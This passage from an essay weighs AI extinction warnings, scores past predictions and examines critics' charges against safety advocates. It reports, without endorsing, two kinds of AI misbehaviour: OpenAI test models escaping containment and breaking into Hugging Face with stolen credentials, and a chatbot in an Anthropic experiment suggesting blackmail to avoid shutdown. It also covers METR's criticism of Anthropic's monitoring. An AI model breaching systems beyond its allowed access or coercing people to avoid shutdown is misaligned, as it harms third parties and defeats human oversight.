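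By the same standard, the most valuable statement in the episode was Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger leads the work, would know if there were a plan, and had nothing obvious to gain for the company by saying there wasn't one. Seymour suggests, without offering evidence, that the post was officially approved, while The Next Web treats it as a personal statement. The 10% figure got far more attention, although Hubinger has much less authority on that.

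The last test is outside corroboration. Coxon's claim about what insiders believe passes easily, since Hubinger confirmed it, more than 1,100 employees had signed the July letter, and Anthropic acknowledged the concern in its prospectus. His claim that the companies aren't in control of the risk needs confirmation from someone who has seen the evidence and doesn't work for the companies.

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in October, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's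 methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Sacks says METR is too entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff to count as independent, and the funding ties are a reason for caution. But a friendly inspector would have approved the safeguards, which METR did not do, and one who wanted to spread alarm would not have agreed, as METR did, that the present risk was low. The review also found fault with a reassurance, and reassurances are what a company selling AI has the clearest motive to exaggerate. METR did not estimate the chance of extinction, but it found that Anthropic's models were safe in July largely because of what they couldn't yet do, and Anthropic is working to make them more capable.

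## How earlier warnings and reassurances turned out

Some predictions about AI are now old enough to check. Enough have come true, and enough have not, for both advocates and critics to compile a list that sounds convincing. It is fairer to choose the rules for judging predictions before looking at the results, and to apply the same rules to people who said there was nothing to worry about.

### Keeping score

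Scoring a prediction requires a clear outcome, a deadline and preferably a probability, and many predictions are too vague to score. After GPT-5 disappointed its users in August 2025, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong", as Obsolete reports. Krishnan didn't say what would count as AGI or how soon "imminent" was, so nobody can score his claim. Still, it's fair to say that one disappointing product couldn't have proved that AGI wasn't imminent.

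Other predictions are clear enough, but their deadlines haven't passed. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei said the industry was six to 12 months from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). A month later Mustafa Suleyman, who used to lead Microsoft's consumer AI, said AI could automate all professional tasks within 18 months. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* cites this as an example of technology leaders trying to outdo each other. Amodei has until January 2027 and Suleyman until August 2027, and a fair scorer leaves each prediction open until its deadline. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project following one famous set of forecasts, has a separate "Not Yet Testable" status. It gives each prediction a page with the original claim, the evidence for and against,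 and what would change the verdict.

The usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 90% to something that happened scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and someone who gave it 10% scores 0.81. A person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

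### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version because the company feared people would use it to mass-produce disinformation. It released larger and larger versions over the following months and the full model that November. The columnist Parmy Olson writes in The Straits Times that "nothing happened", except that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building.

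OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm. OpenAI gave no probability, and the nine-month delay did very little harm, so the precaution may have been sensible anyway. Much better models can now write much better propaganda, but that doesn't make the warning about GPT-2 correct.

Critics still bring up GPT-2 when a company says its AI is dangerous. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that OpenAI has been running the same messaging campaign since 2019. Whatever OpenAI's motive, its false alarm is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence the next time a company holds back a model.

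### Claude Mythos

Anthropic had stronger evidence in April 2026, when it announced it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organizations so they could repair important software first.

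Outsiders could check some of this. Anthropic described a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, and one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. For many flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Changing the document would change the hash, so when Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can confirm that it had them in April. It would be useful if more people recorded their predictions this way.

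Anthropic also predicted that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread to people who might not use them safely, and that the consequences could be severe. Without access to the model, Olson could not easily tell how much of this was scaremongering. The software developer Simon Willison thought that the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models specialized for cyberattacks were only months away, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'Act now'*.

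The abilities did spread quickly. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. By October, outside researchers were using GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes what followed. Another team found the same problem by giving a frontier model little more than an instruction to look for bad vulnerabilities. Amazon reported that attackers were already exploiting it on 17 October, four days before the planned disclosure. The news then got out more than six hours before the fix was due, and some people took their websites offline while they waited.

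Anthropic was therefore right about what Mythos could do and about how soon other models would catch up. Its warning of severe fallout is harder to judge because it had no deadline or probability. Mowshowitz thought the world was lucky that attacks on PHP hadn't grown much larger. He also reports that many people at a small conference the week before had predicted that the internet would become severely hostile within six to 12 months, or by October 2027 at the latest.

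Thickstun was more hopeful, predicting that computer systems will probably become more secure if attackers and defenders have comparable AI. The PHP case fits both possibilities, since defenders found the flaw with AI but attackers were using it before the fix was ready. Thickstun gave no date either, so his prediction should stay open as long as Anthropic's.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Advocates and critics have argued most about the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI (2026), the test environment had no direct internet access, and the company had reduced the models' tendency to refuse dangerous requests so that it could measure the most they could do. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI says its own security team also noticed the activity, which conflicts with accounts that OpenAI learned from Hugging Face about the escape.

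Many advocates took this as a reason to slow down. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that companies should publicly commit to a coordinated slowdown, but that one company stopping alone probably wouldn't achieve much. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew almost the opposite lesson, that AI safety needs openness and broad access to AI for defenders.

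The skeptics disagreed with each other. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Gary Marcus points out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that might have prevented the break-in, and that the models were following instructions to solve a test, not pursuing a goal they had invented. But he also calls the incident a wake-up call, says it showed Mythos was no fluke, and tells people to expect more like it. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, thinks the alarm was hyperbolic. He says "hacking" is the wrong word because OpenAI hadn't restricted the agents properly and they followed a logical path to an outside server.

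Higgins has a point about the restrictions, but it isn't very reassuring, because advocates have long worried that companies will fail to contain their systems properly. OpenAI's own account also includes stolen credentials and previously unknown security flaws, which most people would call hacking.

The break-in was also less surprising than the reaction suggested. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, says expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already led people to expect that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack. Anyone who had followed that evidence learned little from the incident about what AI can do, and more about how well a leading company could contain it.

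### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, contains the most detailed predictions from advocates. In the story, AI agents take over coding and then AI research, and during 2027 they produce a superintelligence. In one of the two endings, people slow down AI development. In the other, as quoted by Pinker, the AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills everyone.

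The title of AI 2027 misled many readers. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, while their medians were somewhat later. Someone can think 2027 is the most likely year and still expect a longer wait, because the remaining probability is spread over many later years. A fair scorer should accept this explanation, though it would have been better to put it prominently on the page from the start.

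In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The table gives some of the results.

| Subject | Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the middle of the year | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation of an AI company | June | OpenAI was worth this much by October |
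| AI agents as personal assistants | Companies advertise them, but few people use them | Correct |
| Coding agents | They work more independently and take instructions through Slack or Teams | Correct about independence, but not much use of Slack or Teams |

They found that overall progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. A simple average of the individual predictions would have given 75%, but they thought the average was a worse indicator and used the less flattering figure. They later raised their estimate to about 75% after getting more data.

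These percentages imply later dates for the scenario's leap to superintelligence, which begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and ends 12 months later. At 65% of the forecast speed, it would begin after 21 / 0.65 = 32 months, in December 2027, and end after 33 / 0.65 = 51 months, in July 2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028, so progress a quarter slower than forecast would delay the leap by no more than about a year. The calculation assumes a steady pace, but in February the forecasters expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

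They have also changed their minds several times. In January 2026, *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (HotNews.ro, 2026) relayed a Guardian report that the team now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Coding agents then improved faster than the team had expected. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", which a company would value more than all its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August it was November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Eli Lifland's median was still January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

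The forecasts changed again on 10 November, mainly because METR found that development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI's contribution to this speed-up was about five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think that, if nobody deliberately slows down, an AI researcher that a company would prefer to the best human team will probably arrive in 2027.

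Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. If METR is right, the people best known for predicting fast progress badly underestimated it, and their forecast has a Brier score of at least (0.04 − 1)² = 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good, but Kokotajlo's median for the same event moved about two years in eight months, so none of his individual dates should carry much weight.

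There is also good evidence on the other side. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on real work inside Google and OpenAI. At Google, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the figure was 16 minutes after some adjustments. The curve in AI 2027 had reached tasks of several months by then, so Naam says the scenario overestimated the length of real-world tasks AI could do by a factor of more than 100.

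This comparison is a little unfair, because the curve covered benchmark tasks and, as Naam acknowledges, the forecasters knew that real work would be harder. But an AI that takes over research has to do real work, so the gap matters. Naam's figures come from OpenAI and Google, and METR's come from Anthropic, so they don't directly contradict each other. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

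The scenario has therefore predicted the direction of events well and their speed fairly well. No one can check its most frightening prediction until the middle of 2030.

### What skeptics said AI wouldn't do

In 2022 Marcus noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at very simple arithmetic, such as working out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander argued that larger models would overcome such failures, while Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum, and in 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow.

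In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander traces similar doubts back to 2019. Alexander is Pinker's opponent and chose the examples, and Pinker could dispute whether progress has been exponential, because people measure it on many scales. But Pinker plainly expected much less improvement than there was, and he made the same kind of mistake more than once.

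Marcus did better in one respect. He was right about what the models of 2022 couldn't do, though that is different from predicting that those failures would last. He was also right in July 2026 that the Hugging Face break-in wouldn't be an isolated case, judging by the four models that Anthropic listed in its prospectus that October. His dismissal of AI 2027 as a work of fiction is harder to score, because he described its form fairly but gave readers no date or event to check.

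Many forecasters besides the two skeptics underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a reader could have forecast well by assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Todd had a reason to want this result, because he had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, but he also judged his own forecasts too slow.

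### Famines, nuclear winter and the year 2000

Critics often compare AI warnings to earlier ones that didn't come true. Their best example is *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines on that scale didn't happen. New crop varieties helped to prevent them, but the prediction was still wrong, because Ehrlich had said that people would starve whatever emergency programs anyone started.

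The warning about nuclear winter hasn't been tested, because there has been no nuclear war since it was made. In the 1980s Carl Sagan and other scientists warned that smoke from such a war would block out the sun and cause worldwide famine. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* lists this, along with school drills and climate warnings, in a long series of apocalypses that failed to arrive. The fear of war could also have been reasonable, even though no war came. If the risk had been 1% a year, the chance of getting through 40 years safely would have been 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. The columnist sensibly concludes that past false alarms don't justify dismissing warnings about AI, though he wants worried scientists to be much more specific.

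The year 2000 computer bug shows why a successful warning can look like a false alarm. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, very little broke on 1 January, and many people decided that the warnings had been hype. Bayesian Investor (2018), an investor's review of a book about disaster warnings, tells would-be warners that people who listen will "merely downplay the risks that you helped them avert".

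Advocates of precautions can't claim credit for every disaster that doesn't happen, because then no warning could ever be wrong. A better test is to compare people who took precautions with people who didn't. Some countries, such as Italy, prepared much less for the Y2K computer bug and also had little trouble, which suggests that part of what other countries spent was unnecessary. But the less prepared countries also benefited from software that companies elsewhere had fixed, so the comparison doesn't show that all the spending was unnecessary.

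The same problem will affect any verdict on Mythos. If Anthropic's partners fixed a flaw in time, nobody will see the attack it would have allowed. Comparing the software they checked with similar software that nobody checked would be fairer than counting disasters.

Extinction warnings are also hard to judge by their record because nobody would survive to confirm one. Imagine 100 planets where scientists warn of a 50% chance of extinction, and suppose they have the odds exactly right. Everyone dies on about 50 of them. On the other 50, newspapers report that the scientists were wrong. Any extinction warning that people can check after its deadline will look like a failure, however good it was, so the fact that all such warnings have failed is almost worthless as evidence.

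Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can learn from having survived, since they couldn't have observed anything else. Scoring predictions about warning signs in weaker AI systems is more practical. Permanent disempowerment, unlike extinction, might also leave many people alive to confirm that it had happened.

### Clarke and Eddy's test for a true warning

In *Warnings*, the 2017 book that Bayesian Investor reviewed, Richard A. Clarke and R. P. Eddy tried to find a general method for recognizing good warnings. Clarke had been a White House counterterrorism official, and Eddy had served on the National Security Council staff. They studied experts who had correctly predicted disasters and been ignored, and called them Cassandras after the woman in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed.

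Their method has 24 criteria under four headings, and Clarke explains the main ones in a video for Big Think. The last column of the table applies them to AI.

| Heading | What Clarke and Eddy look for | AI extinction warnings |
|---|---|---|
| The person warning | A recognized expert who works from data, feels personally responsible and typically hasn't predicted a disaster before | Hinton fits most of this. Yudkowsky has warned of the same disaster for many years, mostly from argument |
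| The decision makers | Nobody is clearly in charge, leaders have other plans, or they can't follow the technical case | Fits well |
| The issue | It has never happened before, sounds ridiculous or would require enormous changes | Fits very well |
| The critics | They reject the warning without disputing the data, or someone is paying them | Mixed. Pinker and Barnett argue in detail, while others mostly attack motives |

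AI does well on this test, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the warnings are true. The criteria about the issue and the decision makers explain why people might ignore a true warning, but people would often ignore a false one for the same reasons. For example, a warning that lizards are about to seize the government also describes something unprecedented and sounds ridiculous.

Clarke says the person giving the warning is the most important factor. This is more useful, but the book mostly chooses people who turned out to be right. Bayesian Investor points out that thousands of people as competent as the analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008 are always warning about some company or other. Suppose experts give 1,000 warnings, of which 10 are true, and the criteria fit 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Then 8 true warnings and 198 false ones would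 pass, so a warning that passed would have only about a 4% chance of being true.

The method works poorly even on one of its own main examples. Harry Markopolos went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission six times with evidence that Bernie Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, and the lawyers there didn't understand the mathematics. When Bayesian Investor applied the criteria to this case, it came out as a somewhat low priority. The reviewer also began applying them to other warnings, including the old joke about the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide (water), and the answer was repeatedly "maybe".

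The criteria can help someone decide which warnings to investigate. A rise in probability from 1% to 4% isn't enough to believe a warning, but it may well justify a few weeks of an analyst's time. Clarke's questions about critics are particularly useful here. He describes asking other experts about James Hansen, a climate scientist who expected the sea to rise faster than the UN did. They had many complaints about Hansen's methods, but never said that his data was wrong. Hansen replied that to satisfy them he would have to melt Greenland repeatedly. AI extinction is at least as hard to test by experiment, but the people warning of it have much less data than Hansen had.

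In a commentary for the technology site GeekWire when the book came out, Clarke and Eddy asked whether Yudkowsky's warnings about AI make him a modern Cassandra, and left the question open. They compared him with the engineers who warned about the seals on the space shuttle Challenger, but those engineers were worried about one known part on one particular launch. Yudkowsky told Clarke and Eddy that superintelligence might be five, 40 or 60 years away and that nobody on the planet knew, which was honest but left little to check.

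Bayesian Investor thinks Clarke and Eddy's book describes Yudkowsky's concerns fairly well but makes two mistakes. Clarke and Eddy write that nearly every expert expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, within 70 years, and that most expect it by 2040. Fewer than half expected one at all, and Clarke and Eddy may have confused it with human-level AI. They also write that Yudkowsky wants to control AI through a system of checks and balances, but such a system would hardly work in the scenario he fears, because AI would be far more capable than humans.

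### From capabilities to extinction

Most of the predictions we can score so far are about what AI can do and how soon, and advocates have done better than skeptics on these. We can use Carlsmith's argument to estimate how much that should matter. If his first two premises, that people can build very capable AI and will have strong reasons to use it, were certain and his other estimates stayed the same, his overall probability would rise from 5.1% to 9.9% (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95).

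So even a perfect record on capabilities would less than double Carlsmith's estimate. The remaining steps are about whether AI will seek power, whether people can stop it and how bad the result would be. Fast progress could also make those steps more likely by leaving people less time to solve the problems, but that needs a separate argument.

The skeptics' mistakes likewise cast doubt only on similar claims. Pinker underestimated language models, so his readers should be suspicious if he says that AI won't be able to do something soon. But GPT-4's arithmetic isn't evidence for or against his separate claim that an intelligent machine needn't want power.

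Kokotajlo's record is a good reason to take seriously his view that AI could soon automate most of its own development, even if his exact dates keep moving. It is a much weaker reason to accept his estimate of an 80% chance that AI kills everyone, because that estimate depends mostly on how such an AI would behave, and hardly anyone has made predictions about that behavior that can be scored yet.

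## What critics call the advocates, and whether the charges matter

Critics of AI doomsday warnings often spend more time on the people giving them than on AI. They call the advocates a cult, a clique, science-fiction fans or preppers, and accuse them of running a paid campaign and distracting everyone from real problems. Some of these charges are at least partly true. But rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without examining the reasons for it, is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is an unreliable source of chemistry, but other chemists could still test the idea, and benzene does have a ring structure.

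Readers can examine Carlsmith's six premises without knowing who his friends are. But someone who believes in a 50% risk because a well-informed person said so is relying on that person's judgment, so it matters who pays that person, whom they talk to and what happens to colleagues who disagree. Chemists would likewise have had good reason to ask about Kekulé's dreams if he had asked them to accept benzene's ring structure because his dreams were usually right. Every p(doom) depends partly on judgment, so facts about the group are sometimes relevant.

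### Religion and cults

Émile Torres, a philosopher who promoted longtermism for about a decade before turning against it, has made the most detailed version of the religion charge. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres coined TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism all look forward to technology that will transform human beings or produce minds far greater than ours. Rationalism is the community that grew up around LessWrong, and effective altruism tries to work out how to do the most good. Longtermism holds that the far future matters enormously, partly because so many people could live in it.

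In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls this bundle a secular religion. Its heaven is a civilization of immortal "posthumans" among the stars, and AGI is either the god who will build it or a demon. If Torres is right, "doomers" and the people who want to build AI as fast as possible share a faith and disagree mainly about what AGI will bring. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, also traces the ambition to build AGI to the 20th-century eugenics movement.

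Torres offers more specific evidence for the harsher charge, that the movement is an apocalypse cult. Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* quotes leaked minutes from an invitation-only workshop on AI safety in Berkeley in late 2022. One participant suggested imitating Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist who mailed bombs to academics, by sending bombs to DeepMind and OpenAI, and added "lol". The minutes also include a proposal to kill all AI researchers. Torres admits it isn't clear how serious anyone was. Torres has also received anonymous threats, including one about broken kneecaps. About ten effective altruists, Torres reports, criticized their own movement anonymously because they feared for their careers and funding.

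Others have made the comparison more casually. Yann LeCun called AI doomism almost indistinguishable from "an apocalyptic religion", and reviewers have compared Yudkowsky and Soares's book with Scientology. Greg Epstein, who studies religion, pointed to the billions of dollars at stake and asked how much more "cult-y" the rationalists would have to be to count as a cult. His answer, quoted in *Rationalist community* on Kris Yotam's wiki, was "Not much". But money and influence don't make a group a cult, since most large political parties have both and aren't cults.

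Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, replies to Torres. Brennan accepts that the label identifies assumptions that Yudkowsky shares with his opponents, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections. But many people worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets, and Torres tends to write as if anyone who holds one of the seven views holds them all. Brennan condemns the threats, but adds that people also send death threats over movies and that no leading figure in these movements supports harassment.

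Brennan's best point is that the main disagreement is about facts. Whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI might cause extinction within 30 years, not on their philosophy. Torres, for example, rejects the whole TESCREAL outlook but still supports a moratorium on AI research.

Thelot (2026) argues in *The AI Apocalypse* that AI doom belongs to the very old genre of stories about the end of the world. These stories typically go through six stages: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a paradise. Thelot finds all six in talk about AI, with the researcher who solves alignment as the savior. He concludes that policymakers need not worry much about the warnings, which interest him mainly for the ancient fears they reveal.

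A warning can fit the pattern and still be true. One of Thelot's own examples is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. If astronomers found a real asteroid heading for Earth, the story would have the same stages and someone would still have to divert it. The AI version also combines the beliefs of two groups. The idea of paradise comes mostly from enthusiasts, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence.

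Landau-Taylor (2025), a hostile critic, compares the advocates with early Christians and Marxists in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. The leaders of those movements were careful not to name a date, while their followers expected the great change in their own lifetimes. He thinks the pattern is worth understanding but accepts that it doesn't directly bear on whether any such prediction is true.

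The evidence offered for the cult charge is more useful for other questions. The workshop minutes are a reason to worry about what a few frightened people might do, especially since someone later threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The anonymous criticism is a reason to trust the movement's estimates less, because agreement among those who remain is weaker evidence if people expect to lose funding for disagreeing.

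### A closed circle

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects to the way like-minded people live and work together in Bay Area communities. Many rationalists there live in shared communities, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a similar criticism of the field's institutions. Researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual community outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems.

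Thorstad, an outsider, said in an October 2025 interview for the podcast Into AI Safety that people kept asking him to respond to forum posts, blog posts and Discord chats that had never gone through peer review. When he decided to write a reply, around 2021, he found only one argument with enough scholarly support to merit it, the singularity hypothesis. It predicts that the intelligence of AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond our own. Some people answered his objections by saying they had never meant that growth would accelerate. Thorstad thinks they were changing the claim to escape the criticism.

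If he is right, that is a bad sign, because a group that redefines its claims when challenged won't learn much from its critics. But Thorstad has some sympathy for a different response, that newer arguments have better data behind them and don't need the singularity. Where the advocates live also has no bearing on whether AI progress accelerates. METR's finding that development at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is some evidence that it does, although a doubling falls far short of the sustained acceleration in the claims Thorstad criticized.

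The problem is more serious for estimates than for arguments, because people choose whether to join the movement. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *large epistemological concerns i should maybe have about ea*, one member conceded that anyone who considers AI risk bad science fiction will probably stay out of the movement or work on something else. Suppose 1,000 people hear the argument for extinction and 100 of them find it convincing. If 60 of those 100 join the movement, and only 9 of the other 900 do, a survey of members will find that 87% are convinced, even though only 10% of the people who heard the argument were.

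Another member of the forum replied that effective altruists and rationalists may be the largest expert group "by default", because hardly anyone else has thought about the question for long. This is partly true and makes their work worth reading, but it is a poor reason to adopt their estimates when groups recruited in other ways, such as the AI Impacts respondents and the superforecasters, have given medians of 10% or less. A reader whose estimate came mostly from Bay Area insiders who put the risk at 50% or 90% should lower it considerably, though not to zero, after learning how the group formed.

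### Science fiction

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, calls doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and says they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". He thinks AI companies find them tempting because such arguments help recruit certain kinds of people, according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* likewise includes having watched or read too much science fiction in its checklist for spotting doomers.

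The advocates have made it easier to dismiss their warnings as science fiction. Coxon wrote after his resignation that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", and the scenarios advocates do describe tend to involve drones, engineered plagues and robot factories. But Jules Verne wrote about a trip to the Moon in 1865, and H. G. Wells about a time machine in 1895. People have since travelled to the Moon but not through time, and nobody could have predicted that difference from the fact that both stories were science fiction.

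A better version of the objection is that a detailed story tends to feel more likely than a vague one because it is easier to imagine, although every added detail makes it less likely. A reader who finishes AI 2027 with a much higher p(doom) should ask whether the scenario gave them new evidence or just a vivid picture. Describing AI in human terms may have a similar effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that such language makes speculative minds more vivid, but adds that researchers still need to test how much this contributes to misplaced fear.

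To be useful, a critic of a scenario that sounds like science fiction has to find the step that fails. The RAND researchers did this for nuclear war, concluding that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. They also identified what could change that, such as a military making AI part of its chain of decisions about nuclear weapons. Guerrero-Saade could do something similar for cyberattacks, which he knows far more about than most advocates do. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet by linking infected machines. A security researcher's reasons for doubting that would be much more useful than the word "childish".

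### A funded campaign

David Sacks blames public dislike of AI on what he calls "the Doomer Industrial Complex", and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt article, calls the warnings "Panic-as-a-Business". They allege that donors pay for the alarm, which is a different charge from saying that AI companies use it as marketing.

Much of it is true. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. Some organizations have since started paying to reach the general public:

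- ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all its own YouTube videos in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million.
- The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a program for digital media, on which it plans to spend $100,000 a month.
- The Frame Fellowship supported experienced video creators for eight weeks, on the condition that 60% of what they made in that time was about AI's effects on society, such as automation or catastrophe.

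Some of the donors also have money in AI. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. According to Techdirt, a $10 million donation from Elon Musk, who now has his own AI company, launched the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Musk's foundation supplied €3.5 million of the institute's €4 million budget in 2021.

Paying for an audience doesn't make a claim false. Health charities pay for advertisements saying that smoking causes cancer, and it does. The people who were paid didn't always agree with the advocates, either. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans toward thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the other views seriously.

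The funding does affect what viewers can conclude from seeing so many warnings. If ten creators warn about AI in the same month and one organization paid all ten, the viewer has learned about one organization's opinion. Competition for views can also distort the evidence. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Hardly anyone watched it until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. The experiment was real, but the video probably gave many of those viewers a more frightening idea of it than the paper would have.

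The advocates also have much less money than the industry they criticize. Jacob Haimes, who hosts Into AI Safety, estimated that spending on AI safety in 2024 was about $180 million, while private investment in AI was about $150 billion, more than 800 times as much. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump have also backed super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections, and Sacks has started one.

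### Helping to build what they fear

A more embarrassing charge is that the advocates helped create the companies they now warn about. Landau-Taylor lists many connections. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute, and Tallinn was another important early investor. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed a letter about AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, then co-founded OpenAI months later. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky got a seat on its board. When Dario and Daniela Amodei left to start Anthropic in 2021, they cited ideas about alignment that came from the rationalists. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried, soon invested $500 million in Anthropic.

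The advocates also had some warning that this might happen. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leading rationalists whether publicity about the dangers of AI might inspire people to build it faster. Both thought it entirely plausible but didn't seem especially interested.

People inside the movement make similar criticisms. Some leading advocates now regret helping to launch the companies. Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much. He doesn't think they raise the alarm to help the companies.

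Landau-Taylor overstates the case when he says the advocates caused the fate they wanted to prevent. Large technology companies had their own reasons to invest in AI, so similar laboratories might have appeared anyway, perhaps a few years later. But even if he is completely right, that should not comfort anyone who fears extinction, because if AI is dangerous and the advocates sped it up, the danger is closer than it would have been without them.

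But the advocates' record is a good reason to doubt their strategies. Those who funded AI companies to make AI safer, and later regretted it, should expect hard questions about their next plan. Landau-Taylor predicts that if the advocates persuade the US government that AI is all-powerful, the government will respond by developing AI for the military.

### Distraction from present harms

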